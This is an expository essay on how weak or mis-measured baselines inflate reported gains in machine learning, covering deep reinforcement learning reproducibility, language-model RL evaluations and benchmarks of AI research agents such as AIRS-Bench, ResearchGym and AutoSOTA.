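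Li (2026) argues in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* that agents do more than adjust settings. Two agents, running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, carried out 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. In the later experiments, network design explained 94% of the variation in scores, and the other settings explained 6%. After 50 trials, the agents reached an average precision of 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search.

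But the 94% describes the task rather than the agents' skill. Most of it reflects the choice among six networks for extracting features from the video, one of which was far better than the others. The best results of the random search all used that network too. The comparison at 50 trials is also uneven, because Li starts counting after the last of four bug fixes. By then the agents had more than 7,000 earlier experiments to draw on, whereas the random search started from nothing.

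### Beating a cheap search and being useful

A control of this kind can show whether an agent adds anything to a simple search with the same budget, but not whether the result is useful. Another of the nine mathematical problems is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. Repeated sampling did better than ShinkaEvolve, finding an arrangement of 438 spheres to its 402, but mathematicians already knew an arrangement of 592, so neither result is an advance. The bound of 0.3482 on the uncertainty inequality does improve on 0.3521, even though the simplest method could find it.

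Another reason the gains in Autoresearch are hard to value is that they come from a very small model that trains for five minutes. The work on optimisers shows that an advantage in small models can disappear in larger ones unless researchers rescale the settings correctly.

An agent that ties with TPE may contribute more to research than its score suggests. Before TPE could run, Ferreira and colleagues had to decide which settings it could change and over what ranges. The code-editing agent reached the same score without that preparation, using the training script and a short description of the goal. Such an agent would add little accuracy for a laboratory that already tunes its models well, but it might save time for the person who sets up the search. Measuring that saving would require recording the hours of human work each method needed, which none of these experiments did.

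## Repeating the same experiment: deep reinforcement learning

Three seeds were too few to tell whether Claude Opus or TPE did better on Karpathy's training program. The problem is worse in reinforcement learning. There, a program takes an action, such as moving a simulated leg, receives a reward, which is a number that reflects how well it is doing, and adjusts itself to collect higher rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and its way of choosing them is called its policy.

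Most machine-learning programs learn from a fixed set of examples, but a reinforcement learning program creates its own by acting, so early luck can affect everything it learns later. A simulated robot that stumbles on a good stride will practise it, while an identical robot with a different random seed may keep shuffling and never discover the stride. Chance enters through the random starting values, as it usually does in machine learning, but also through the actions the program tries while exploring and often through the simulated world itself.

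### One algorithm that looked like two

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, tested four popular algorithms on simulated robots. They ran one of them, TRPO, ten times on a running robot called HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two averages looked like results from different algorithms (p = 0.0016). A researcher who labelled one group "baseline" and the other "new method" could have reported an improvement.

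Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of those splits will always look lopsided, so the experiment shows that such a mistake is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens. But the conditions for it were common. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer. Some researchers also reported only the best few of their runs, which adds a selection effect.

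Other differences came from the code and the settings rather than from luck. With the same settings, TRPO averaged 1,939 points on HalfCheetah in its inventors' original code, 834 in a second team's code and 205 in a third version. But the third version did best on Hopper, a one-legged robot. Settings mattered as much. An algorithm called PPO scored 2,790 on Hopper with a small policy network and 61 with a larger one, although the larger network might have done well if other settings had changed with it.

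Henderson and colleagues recommend that anyone who re-implements a baseline first check that it matches the originally published score. This catches errors in the re-implementation, but not a poor setup in the original.

### Techniques found only in the code

PPO is the successor to TRPO, and papers had reported that it scored higher. Both algorithms limit how much the policy may change at each step, because a large change can ruin what the program has learned. TRPO measures the overall change and keeps it below a fixed limit. PPO uses clipping, a rule that takes less computation and compares an action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the old one. If an action with a probability of 0.50 turned out well and the limit is a typical 20%, raising that probability improves PPO's training objective only up to 0.60.

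Researchers generally credited clipping for PPO's better scores. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, read the standard PPO code and found nine other techniques that the PPO paper had barely mentioned or left out. One divides the rewards by a running measure of their spread, and another gradually lowers the learning rate. The TRPO baseline had none of them, although they work with almost any algorithm of this kind. Engstrom and colleagues therefore ran both algorithms with and without the extra techniques on three simulated robots, and averaged at least 80 runs for each result.

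| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra techniques | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with them | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

The first two rows give the usual comparison, in which PPO scores 501, 470 and 220 points higher than TRPO. When neither algorithm has the extra techniques, PPO scores 56 points lower on Walker2d and only 99 and 88 points higher on the other two robots. When both have them, PPO scores 242 and 47 points higher on the first two robots, and TRPO scores 224 points higher on the third.

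Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the techniques account for most of PPO's advantage. That is right for Hopper and Humanoid, but on Walker2d the techniques account for anywhere from about half of the advantage to all of it, depending on which pair of rows one compares. The comparison in the last row is also slightly biased toward TRPO, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the combination of techniques that suited it best, while PPO kept its standard set. They ran the same kind of search for a version of PPO without clipping, and on all three robots it beat PPO with clipping but no extra techniques.

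A researcher who implemented PPO from the description of its core algorithm would have got a baseline that performed 15 to 17% worse than the standard code, and running more seeds would not have fixed this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, now teaches that the implementation is part of the algorithm.

### Learning Atari games from two hours of play

Old Atari video games are a standard test for reinforcement learning, and programs used to need enormous amounts of practice to play them. Rainbow, one of the best programs of 2018, was designed for 50 million interactions (an interaction is one action and its result). *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) introduced SimPLe, a program that needed only about 100,000, or two hours of play. SimPLe learns a model that predicts the game's next screen and reward, then practises inside that model. It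 learned faster than Rainbow on nearly all of 26 games, and more than ten times as fast on a few.

Rainbow stores its past interactions and learns from them repeatedly, rather than predicting screens. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides argue in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) that this serves much the same purpose as practising in a model, because both use extra computation to learn more from the same amount of play. But Rainbow's standard settings suited a program with 50 million interactions. With these settings, it updated its network only once every four interactions and didn't start learning until it had stored 20,000 of them, a fifth of SimPLe's allowance.

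Van Hasselt and colleagues made three changes to Rainbow. It now updated after every interaction, started learning after 1,600 interactions, and looked 20 steps ahead instead of three when it judged an action. This version matched SimPLe's final score after 70,000 interactions. By 100,000, its median score was about 25% higher than SimPLe's, and it was ahead on 17 of the 26 games. It had learned from 3.2 million replayed interactions, while SimPLe had used 15.2 million simulated ones. The team hadn't tuned it exhaustively and expected it could do better. They had an advantage over most researchers, since van Hasselt and Hessel had helped to invent Rainbow.

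Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, similarly had Rainbow update eight times per interaction, 32 times the standard rate. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. The median score over the 26 games was 20.4% for Kielak's version, 10.2% for SimPLe and 2.3% for the Rainbow baseline in the SimPLe paper. SimPLe took more than three weeks to train, and Kielak's version took less than a day.

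The SimPLe team had tuned their Rainbow baseline for small amounts of data, so saying that a baseline was tuned doesn't guarantee that it is strong. Kielak also examined EBU, a program that had beaten a standard program called DQN on 20 of 25 games. When DQN could update after every interaction, EBU won only 14.

Kielak attributes the newer programs' apparent advantage to the number of updates. That is probably the main reason, but neither team proved it, because both changed other settings at the same time. The results also don't show that learning a model is pointless. SimPLe still beat Kielak's Rainbow on half the games, and van Hasselt and colleagues expect models to be more useful for planning the next move than for generating extra practice.

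### A hundred runs instead of five

Both retuned Rainbows soon became baselines themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran them and three newer programs 100 times each on the same 26 games. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs. They drew small sets of runs at random from the hundred to see how much a published score might have changed if the experiment had been repeated.

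Some rankings changed. Kielak's Rainbow had a higher published score than van Hasselt's, but the hundred runs suggest that van Hasselt's is better. A newer program, CURL, had also appeared to beat van Hasselt's Rainbow, but its developers had reported the highest score it reached during training rather than the score at the end, as is usual. Van Hasselt's Rainbow scored far above CURL's published result when measured the same way, and Agarwal and colleagues found strong evidence that it was also better when both were measured at the end of training.

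Agarwal and colleagues took one program's scores, artificially raised a copy of them, and checked how many runs it took to detect the difference in the median. Detecting a 25% improvement took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. Few laboratories have the computing power for that many runs. On the full set of more than 50 Atari games, with the standard amount of training, even five runs take over 1,000 days of GPU time.

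Agarwal and colleagues therefore proposed ways to get more information out of a few runs. They first suggest using the stratified bootstrap to report a range instead of a single number. Suppose a program has ten runs on each of 26 games. For each game, a computer draws ten scores at random from the ten available, allowing some to appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates the overall result, and repeats the whole process thousands of times. The reported range contains the middle 95% of these results. In their tests this worked well with ten runs, but with three the ranges were too narrow.

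The second suggestion is to replace the mean and the median with the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of all the scores and averages the rest. One game with a very high score can dominate the mean, and a program could score zero on nearly half the games without affecting the median.

Kielak's scores for the individual games show how much this choice matters. The last column below is a simple version of the interquartile mean, calculated after dropping the six highest and six lowest game averages.

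| | Median | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow in the SimPLe paper | 2% | 11% | 4% |
| SimPLe | 10% | 37% | 18% |
| Kielak's Rainbow | 20% | 29% | 17% |

Kielak's Rainbow has twice SimPLe's median score, but its mean is clearly lower, and their interquartile means are about equal. The original baseline is obviously weak in every column.

Results on other tests were no more reliable. Researchers had long considered a program called C51 much better than DQN, but its interval overlapped heavily with that of DQN with a newer optimiser. On a set of robot control tasks, most programs did not consistently rank above those they had reportedly beaten. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, one program reported as an improvement had only a 40 to 50% chance of outscoring its predecessor on a randomly chosen game.

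Some researchers have since adopted these methods. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports interquartile means with bootstrap intervals.

### Reinforcement learning for language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve how language models reason. In the usual method, the model writes out solutions to mathematics problems, a program checks the final answers, and correct ones earn a reward. The baseline is the same model before this training.

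Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that these comparisons had the same weaknesses. One popular test, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 percentage points. Some published results came from a single attempt at the test, while others were averages of up to 64 attempts. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its score by up to 8 points.

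They then tested many published models under the same conditions, with ten seeds for the smallest tests. R1-Distill, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between seeds. The developers of the three Open-RS models had trained it further and reported large gains. In the re-test, these models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, and chance could easily explain such small gains over R1-Distill. DeepScaleR, also trained from R1-Distill, scored 37.0%. Its lead of 8.3 points over R1-Distill is about three standard errors, and it also did better on the following year's questions.

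The seeds in this study fix only the random choices a finished model makes as it writes its answers. Unlike Agarwal and colleagues, who retrained their Atari programs, the researchers here did not retrain the models. Retraining might have produced a better or worse model, so the measured noise is probably an underestimate.

The gains were much more convincing for base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. On MATH-500, a 500-question test, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3%, and three versions that different teams had trained with reinforcement learning scored between 76.5% and 79.4%. These scores varied by less than 2 points between seeds. However, the model's developers had also released a version trained to follow instructions, which scored 82.9%. Hochlehnert and colleagues found only one reinforcement learning model that consistently beat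 such a version, and it still lost on one of the six tests.

### Base models with scores that were too low

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning for language models. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the developers' official figure or the one from Hochlehnert's team. In most of the papers, the baseline was far too low.

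*Spurious Rewards*, the most surprising of the seven papers, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500 even when it was rewarded at random instead of for correct answers. Graphcore's short review of the paper, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, gives the disputed baseline as 49.4%, about 15 points below the re-measured score. Another of the seven papers described training a smaller model on a single example. Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the critique, gives that model's scores as 36.0% before training and 73.6% after.

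| Model and training | Reported baseline | Re-measured baseline | Reported score after training | Gain over reported baseline | Gain over re-measured baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.2 | 28.8 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one example | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 21.9 |

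The last column is only a rough estimate, because it compares scores from different teams, which used different prompts and scoring programs. A better prompt might have raised the trained model's score too. Finding out would require testing both models in the same way, and Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained models so that others can do this. The estimates for correct rewards and for the single example are at least plausible, since ordinary reinforcement learning produced gains of similar size when Hochlehnert and colleagues tested models before and after training under the same conditions.

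A base model can easily score too low because it doesn't reliably give its answer in the form the scoring program expects. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes a prompt that told models to put the answer in a box and showed a placeholder. Even Qwen3-8B, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, copied the placeholder in 43.8% of its responses. In an example from *Position* (2025), a paper on how to test base models, a model writes a wrong answer and then explains why it is wrong, as a textbook might. A scoring program that reads only the first part marks the response wrong. Training that only taught the model to answer in the expected form would raise its score without improving its mathematics.

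The scoring program can also favour one model over another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes an error of this kind that its authors corrected. Their program took the last option mentioned in a response as the answer, so a model lost the point if it gave the right answer and then explained why the others were wrong. This gave their own trained model, which wrote less, a false lead of 29.8 points on one test.

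Later work from the *Spurious Rewards* team partly supports the critics. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that changing the prompt, with no training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4%. The version of the paper presented at a leading conference in 2026 keeps the 21.4-point gain and attributes it to the clipping rule in the training algorithm, which can strengthen habits the model already had even when the rewards carry no information. That explanation is compatible with a baseline that was too low, since both suggest that the model could already do much of the mathematics.

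*Mirage or Method?* (2025) tested several such surprising claims on different models and tasks. Most of the effects appeared only where the model could already solve many of the problems if given several attempts. On harder tasks, these unusual methods taught the models little, whereas standard reinforcement learning with correct rewards still worked. *Same Answer, New Box* (October 2026) examines how much of the gain on other subjects comes from the form of the answer.

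### Narrow intervals around weak baselines

Repeated runs measure how much a score varies by chance, but a poor set-up can give nearly the same bad score every time, as it did on MovieLens 10M. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points between seeds, yet their score was 15 points higher than the one reported in *Spurious Rewards*. Repeating that paper's baseline test a hundred times with the same prompt would have produced a very precise figure that was still far too low.

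TRPO's results on the Humanoid robot are similar. Without the extra techniques, the 95% interval for its average score was narrow, at 576 to 596. With them, it averaged 1,030. An AI agent that started from the plain version could raise its score by three quarters just by copying techniques from public PPO code, and the improvement would be statistically significant.

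## Published scores as the bar for AI agents

AIRS-Bench takes every reference score from a published paper, and agents beat this "human SOTA" on four of its twenty tasks. What those wins mean therefore depends on how hard people had tried to get the four published scores, and with which tools.

Lupidi and colleagues, a team mainly at Meta, tested 14 agents. Each combined a language model with a scaffold, the program that determines when to call the model and which of its drafts to develop further. An agent had 24 hours on one powerful GPU and ran at least ten separate times on each task. It received the data, a task description and the scoring script, but no starting program or information about the score it had to beat.

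### Choosing the references

Lupidi and colleagues started with the leaderboards on Papers with Code, a website that collected published results for each task and dataset. They kept datasets with a record set since 2020, checked each score against its original paper, confirmed that the measure and test data matched, and replaced the score if they found a better one. This gave about 100 tasks. They then picked 20 on which the agents' average scores were almost the same as on the full set, so the choice of tasks probably didn't favour the agents. Half of the 20 reference scores date from 2024 or later.

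That is more care than most benchmark makers take, but it relied on Papers with Code, which closed in 2025. Lupidi and colleagues write that keeping track of the best results is now harder than ever, because of the number of new papers, the cost of re-running large models and the lack of a common platform. They ask for a new shared record that computers can read. Until there is one, anyone who builds a benchmark has to search the literature dataset by dataset, and any better result they miss leaves the reference score too low.

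### The four wins

| Task | Reference | Method behind the reference | Best agent run | Agent's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK, classifying sentence pairs | 90.5% | One language model (RoBERTa) | 93.1% | Ten trained networks of two kinds, combined |
| SICK, rating similarity | 0.854 | RoBERTa-large with a new loss | 0.89 | Weighted average of three models |
| WinoGrande, common-sense questions | 85.4% | T5-3B, a language model from before 2021 | 88% | DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model from 2021 |
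| Rideshare, forecasting (lower is better) | 1.185 | General forecasting model, not trained on this data | 1.153 | Small network trained on this data |

All the language models in the table had already been trained on large amounts of text, so researchers and agents only had to fine-tune them, which means training them a little further on the task's examples.

In the first task, the program has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The reference score comes from *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*, a 2023 paper by Kalouli and colleagues that is mainly about faults in the dataset. They fine-tuned RoBERTa in the ordinary way. The agent fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and the newer DeBERTa-v3-large five times each, using a different four-fifths of the training data each time, and then fitted a simple statistical model that learned how much weight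 to give each one. This lowered the error rate from 9.5% to 6.9%.

Lupidi and colleagues call this an original solution, but combining models in this way is routine in Kaggle contests, and the agent's instructions included the role of "Kaggle grandmaster" and a suggestion to split the data into five parts. The win shows that the agent can carry out a fairly complicated procedure without mistakes, but we can't conclude from it that people would have found 93.1% hard to reach, because the people who set the reference score were studying something else.

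The similarity task has a different problem, which is that the agent may have beaten the reference method, CoSENT, by solving an easier problem. CoSENT embeds each sentence separately so that a search engine can store millions of embeddings and compare them quickly, whereas the agent only had to rate the given pairs. Two of the agent's three models learned to predict the rating directly. If they read both sentences together, they had an easier task, and networks that do this usually predict ratings better than those that have to summarise each sentence on its own.

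The Rideshare comparison is the least even. The dataset has 2,304 hourly records of Uber and Lyft data, such as prices and requests, from New York in late 2018, and the program has to predict the next 48 hours. The score is the mean absolute error, the average distance between prediction and outcome. The reference score, 1.185, comes from a model that had learned to forecast from other data and had never trained on these records. The agent trained a bidirectional GRU, a fairly old type of network, on the records and got an error 2.7% lower. People publish such reference scores to show how well a general model handles unfamiliar data, so 1.185 is a poor guide to how well people can forecast this data with a model trained on it.

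All four wins also come from best runs. Each task had at least 140 runs (14 agents with at least ten runs each), and only 1.58% of all results were above the reference. Lupidi and colleagues count a task as a win if at least one run beat the reference. They also computed Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players, with the published scores as an extra player. The published scores were rated 1,674 and the best agent 1,146. With a 528-point difference, the published score would be better than that agent's about 95% of the time.

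### WinoGrande in detail

WinoGrande tests common sense with sentences that have a blank and two possible words to fill it. One sentence explains why somebody always visits a friend instead of inviting him over, and the program has to work out whose home is smaller. The answers to the test questions were never released, so researchers usually report scores on the 1,267 validation questions, as *WinoWhat* (2025) explains. The AIRS-Bench reference is also a validation score, and the benchmark needs public answers to grade its agents, so the agent's score and the reference seem to come from the same questions.

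Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *TTTTTackling WinoGrande Schemas*, set that reference in March 2020. It is the oldest of the twenty. Their paper is a short report on a single entry to the WinoGrande leaderboard, which beat the previous record by more than five points on the leaderboard's own measure. They skipped the largest version of T5 because they didn't have the computing power. (One of them, Jimmy Lin, had written the essay against weak baselines in document retrieval two years before.)

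The paper reports a higher score than 85.4%. T5 answers by producing a word, and Lin and colleagues first trained it to produce "entailment" or "contradiction". When they used "true" and "false" instead, its accuracy rose to 86.5%. That result is in the same table as the reference score, so someone checking by hand could have found it.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) lists later teams that trained T5 on WinoGrande together with other question-answering or common-sense data. *WinoWhat* cites 87.5% for GPT-4 when given only a few examples of the task, though some of the questions may have been in its pretraining data. People score 94% on the same task, so "human SOTA" is well below what humans can do.

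The agent won by fine-tuning DeBERTa-v3-large in the standard way. This model didn't exist when Lin and colleagues did their work, and it was the newest of the 193 models that Lupidi and colleagues had stored for the agents. Picking it was a good decision, but most of the improvement over the 2020 result probably comes from the people who built DeBERTa.

AIRS-Bench rescales scores by the logarithm of the distance to a perfect score. If φ(s) = −log₁₀(perfect score − s), then:

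normalised score = (φ(agent) − φ(worst)) / (φ(reference) − φ(worst))

For WinoGrande, this example treats the agent's score as exactly 0.88, although Lupidi and colleagues give only two decimals. A perfect score is 1. The worst score comes from the worst run by any agent. The paper doesn't list it, so the example assumes 0.5, the result of guessing. Then φ(agent) is −log₁₀(0.12), or 0.921, φ(reference) is −log₁₀(0.146), or 0.836, and φ(worst) is 0.301. The agent's normalised score is 0.620/0.535, or 1.16. The next table repeats the calculation with other references.

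| Reference | Distance from perfect | Agent's normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| T5-3B, as AIRS-Bench lists it (85.4%) | 0.146 | 1.16 |
| T5-3B with "true" and "false" (86.5%) | 0.135 | 1.09 |
| GPT-4 with a few examples (87.5%) | 0.125 | 1.03 |
| People answering the questions (94%) | 0.060 | 0.67 |

The assumption about the worst run matters little, since a worst score of 0.45 would give 1.15 in the first row. Rounding matters more, since a true agent score of 0.875 would lower the first figure to 1.13 and the third to exactly 1. Without logarithms, the first figure would be only 1.07, so the logarithmic scale roughly doubles the apparent lead.

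The agent answered about 33 more questions correctly than the listed reference, 19 more than the better version of T5 and six more than GPT-4. It therefore still beats T5 after the correction, but it doesn't beat the best published result if anybody has scored above 88% on these questions.

### References that the agents could hardly reach

Some of the sixteen losses are equally weak evidence about research ability. In one task, agents had to write a program that solves short arithmetic word problems from a dataset called SVAMP. The reference score, 94.2%, comes from a paper whose method was a better prompt for GPT-4. The agents had one GPU, 24 hours and a collection of models no newer than 2021. They could have downloaded newer ones, but in one of the two set-ups they first had to switch off an offline mode. Their average normalised score on this task was 0.01.

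On APPS, a set of programming problems, the reference score of 18.7% comes from Code Llama, a language model that Meta trained on a very large amount of code. The agents averaged 0.00. In both cases, the reference score depended on a large model that an agent couldn't train in a day.

More than 40% of all runs ended without a valid entry, often because the agent submitted its work in the wrong format or lost its intermediate results. Those runs counted as zero, which is one reason even the best agent averaged only 0.40. The test used language models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o, o3-mini and gpt-oss-120b. Today's models are much better at long programming tasks and would probably lose less often. But the references would still have the same faults, and better agents would only produce more wins like the one on Rideshare.

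### Beating the baselines that a paper supplies

ResearchGym gives an agent a paper's code with the paper's own method removed. The agent receives the data, the scoring program, and the older methods the paper compared its own with, along with their scores, and has to invent something better. Garikaparthi and colleagues used GPT-5 to search 1,387 papers from leading 2025 conferences for suitable ones, and chose five by hand from a shortlist of 90.

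In this design, the lower reference score is that of the best supplied baseline, and the upper one is that of the missing method. Garikaparthi and colleagues put each missing method back into the code and got close to the published score, so the upper reference can be approximately reproduced, but they did not retune the baselines.

An agent based on GPT-5 made three runs at each of the five tasks. It had the code for the baseline methods, but it beat them in only one of the 15 runs, by 11.5%, and fell short of them in the other 14. In the successful run it also beat the missing method, which came from a paper that had earned a "spotlight" at the conference ICML. Because the sample is small, the true success rate could be anywhere between almost zero and about 32%, assuming the runs were independent. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable. Most of this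 unreliability is hard to see in the normalised scores, because a run that does worse than the baseline can still get above 0.9 of the missing method's score.

If baselines in papers are often poorly tuned, an agent with the code and up to 24 hours should have been able to find some easy gains, but the GPT-5 agent mostly didn't. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe it as impatient, too confident in weak ideas and bad at managing its time, and its scores stopped rising after about nine hours. A weak baseline inflates an agent's result only if the agent is competent enough to exploit it, so errors in reference scores may have mattered less for the agents of 2025 than they do for stronger ones.

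### 105 improved papers

*AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports far more success. The system starts from a published paper and tries to improve its method. Eight agents divide up the work. They find the code and data, decide which number in the paper to beat, get the program to run, fix what breaks, and propose and test changes. One of the eight only checks for invalid gains, such as those caused by a change to the scoring or a leak from the test data.

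The system produced what Li and colleagues call new SOTA models for 105 papers from eight leading conferences. The average improvement was nearly 10%, and each paper took about five hours.

"New SOTA" here means only that the system beat the method in the paper it started from. It doesn't have to beat later results from other researchers on the same data. A paper from a leading conference usually claimed the best result when it appeared, but that may have been a year or more earlier.

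Li and colleagues describe the comparison in two ways. Their summary refers to models that "surpass the original reported methods", which suggests a comparison with the numbers printed in the papers. Under their formal definition, the new version must score higher than the system's own re-run of the original code, and that re-run only has to come close to the printed number. For example, if a paper reports 80, the re-run gets 78 and the new version gets 81, the gain is 3 points over the re-run but 1 point over the printed number. The re-run is the fairer comparison, because both versions then run on the same machine with the same software. But if the system made a small mistake when it set up the original, correcting that mistake later will look like progress.

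The definition also uses a single evaluation to set the target and to judge whether a new version is better. It doesn't require separate data for choosing between versions. If the system tried many changes and kept the one with the highest test score, some of the 10% is a selection effect.

The average is hard to interpret because it combines different measures from language models, image recognition and forecasting. Raising accuracy from 95% to 95.5%, for example, is an improvement of about 0.5% in accuracy but 10% in errors. If the average covers only the 105 successes, it also leaves out the papers where the system found nothing. Li and colleagues also restricted the test to papers with public code that was nearly ready to run and not too expensive, which are the ones an agent is most likely to manage.

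Even with these reservations, 105 papers are a lot. Errors in the re-run or lucky test scores could explain many small gains, but probably not an average gain of nearly 10%. Li and colleagues present case studies to show that their system goes beyond "routine hyperparameter tuning" and redesigns networks and algorithms. The simplest interpretation is that anyone who spends five more hours on the code from a recent conference paper can often improve its results by a large margin.

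Each paper had compared its new method with older ones, but AutoSOTA spent its five hours only on the new method. The older methods might have improved by 10% too, so the papers' original comparisons may not hold. When Shehzad and Jannach tuned only one of seven recommender systems at a time, any of the seven could score best. An automated system that improves only one side of each comparison does the same thing on a larger scale.

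### Plain baselines from half an hour of computing

Ellington and colleagues used an AI to test the papers instead. Claude Opus 5 wrote baselines for 36 prediction tasks, all from studies of new deep-learning methods in journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Their measure, simple baseline strength, is the normalised score with a trivial predictor as the starting point and the deep-learning method as the reference.

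One task is to predict how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein. The trivial predictor has an error of 2.172 and the published network 1.308. A hypothetical baseline with an error of 1.40 would close 0.772 of the 0.864 gap between them, or 89%.

The median strength was 95.5%, but the mean was only 85.7% because six tasks were below 50%. All six use raw data such as DNA sequences or the positions of atoms, although other tasks with the same kind of input scored well.

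In each attempt, the model wrote one script and ran it once, for at most 30 minutes on four CPUs, with no GPU, internet access or pretrained networks. Ellington and colleagues made five attempts per task. Of the 180 attempts, 23 crashed before making any predictions. Counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and does not change the median.

Calling these baselines "simple" is imprecise. The instructions asked for a "reasonable" baseline, and 47 of the 157 working scripts used PyTorch, so many of those 47 probably trained neural networks. Another 85 used gradient-boosted trees, an older method that adds up many small decision rules. It is more accurate to say that half an hour of low-cost computing recovered most of the published gain, sometimes with a neural network.

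Ellington and colleagues list several weaknesses in their comparison. They had to reconstruct each task from public data, and the match isn't exact where data or code had changed since publication. They took the deep-learning scores from the papers instead of rerunning the methods. For 13 tasks, the published figure summarises several splits of the data, but the baseline ran on only one. The studies are also not typical of the literature, because all of them had made their data public.

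The most worrying weakness is that the model could read the score it was supposed to match in the documentation of at least 23 tasks, though this probably did little harm. The model had only one run, so it couldn't keep adjusting its script until it reached the target, and the target doesn't reveal any test answers. Ellington and colleagues searched the scripts from the main experiment and found none that contained the published score except by coincidence.

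The model may also have read the papers during its original training. An ablation on nine tasks, four of them from the main set, removed information step by step to test how much the model relied on such knowledge. The median strength was 0.88 with the full paper and all the data, and 0.82 without any of the paper's text, a difference that chance could explain. It dropped to 0.17 without training data and to 0 when the model could also see only the identifiers of the test rows, so the model was learning from the data rather than reciting answers.

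One of these nine tasks is to predict a person's finger force from nerve and muscle signals. In the main experiment, the baseline slightly beat the published network, with a strength of 1.01. In the later experiment, its strength was only 0.15, even with the full paper. The difference seems to come from a one-line instruction in the documentation to use a separate model for each person and direction of movement, which the later experiment left out. Ellington and colleagues' staff or software wrote that line, and it apparently added more to the baseline's strength on this task than the AI model did by itself.

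Here too, the reference scores are too high on some tasks and too low on others. On one task, the deep-learning score is the best of 488 settings the original team tried, so it includes some luck. On two others, the paper's comparison included a rival method that scored slightly better than the study's new method, but Ellington and colleagues left it out because they wanted to test the new one. A baseline that matches the new method on those tasks still trails the best known result.

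### Does closing a baseline gap count as research?

The baselines matched or beat the published scores of 12 papers, which Ellington and colleagues report as a warning about weak comparisons in those papers. A benchmark maker might have reported the same numbers as evidence that an AI equals published human research on a third of tasks from leading journals, in half an hour each and without a GPU. Much of the argument over AIRS-Bench and AutoSOTA is about which of these descriptions is right.

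On one view, beating an under-tuned result shows only that it was under-tuned. The agent that won on WinoGrande applied a standard procedure to a newer model, which any competent student could have done. Rendle and colleagues matched five years of published progress on MovieLens 10M by setting up an old method well, and they presented this as a fault in the literature, not as a discovery. An agent that does the same shouldn't get more credit than they claimed.

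The opposite view is that tuning is a large part of research, so an agent that does it well is doing research. Li and colleagues say that the bottleneck in AI research is the long cycle of writing, debugging and testing code, which takes months of people's time. The published score is also what people achieved, even though they could have tuned the method further. If critics can always reply that people might have done better with more effort, no agent could ever be said to outperform them.

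Calling a baseline under-tuned is a guess until somebody tunes it. Nobody has shown that RoBERTa alone can reach 93.1% on SICK, and on WinoGrande the agent still beats the better version of T5 by 1.5 points. People who dismiss a win because the baseline was under-tuned should say what it would have scored, and with what tuning budget.

But judging agents against what people achieved assumes that those people were trying to get a high score. Kalouli and colleagues were examining a faulty dataset, and the forecasting team wanted to know how a general model performs on data it has never seen, so their scores were by-products of other work. The Netflix Prize better shows what people can do when they try, because its contestants kept improving plain matrix factorisation long after an academic would have stopped and written a paper.

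The two sides are mostly defending different claims. If the claim is that an agent's program scores higher than the one in a paper, it doesn't matter how well people tuned the paper's method. Showing this takes only a correct record, the same test data and enough runs to rule out luck. The second view is also largely right if the claim is that agents can take over useful work. Somebody who wants a better forecasting program doesn't care whether the improvement came from a new idea or a better learning rate, and five hours of computing is cheap.

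How much an agent's tuning helps depends on how much tuning is left to do. Academic code that was abandoned after publication has plenty of easy gains left, but a laboratory that already tunes its models well has far fewer. A high score against published papers is therefore weak evidence about how much agents speed up research at the companies that build them.

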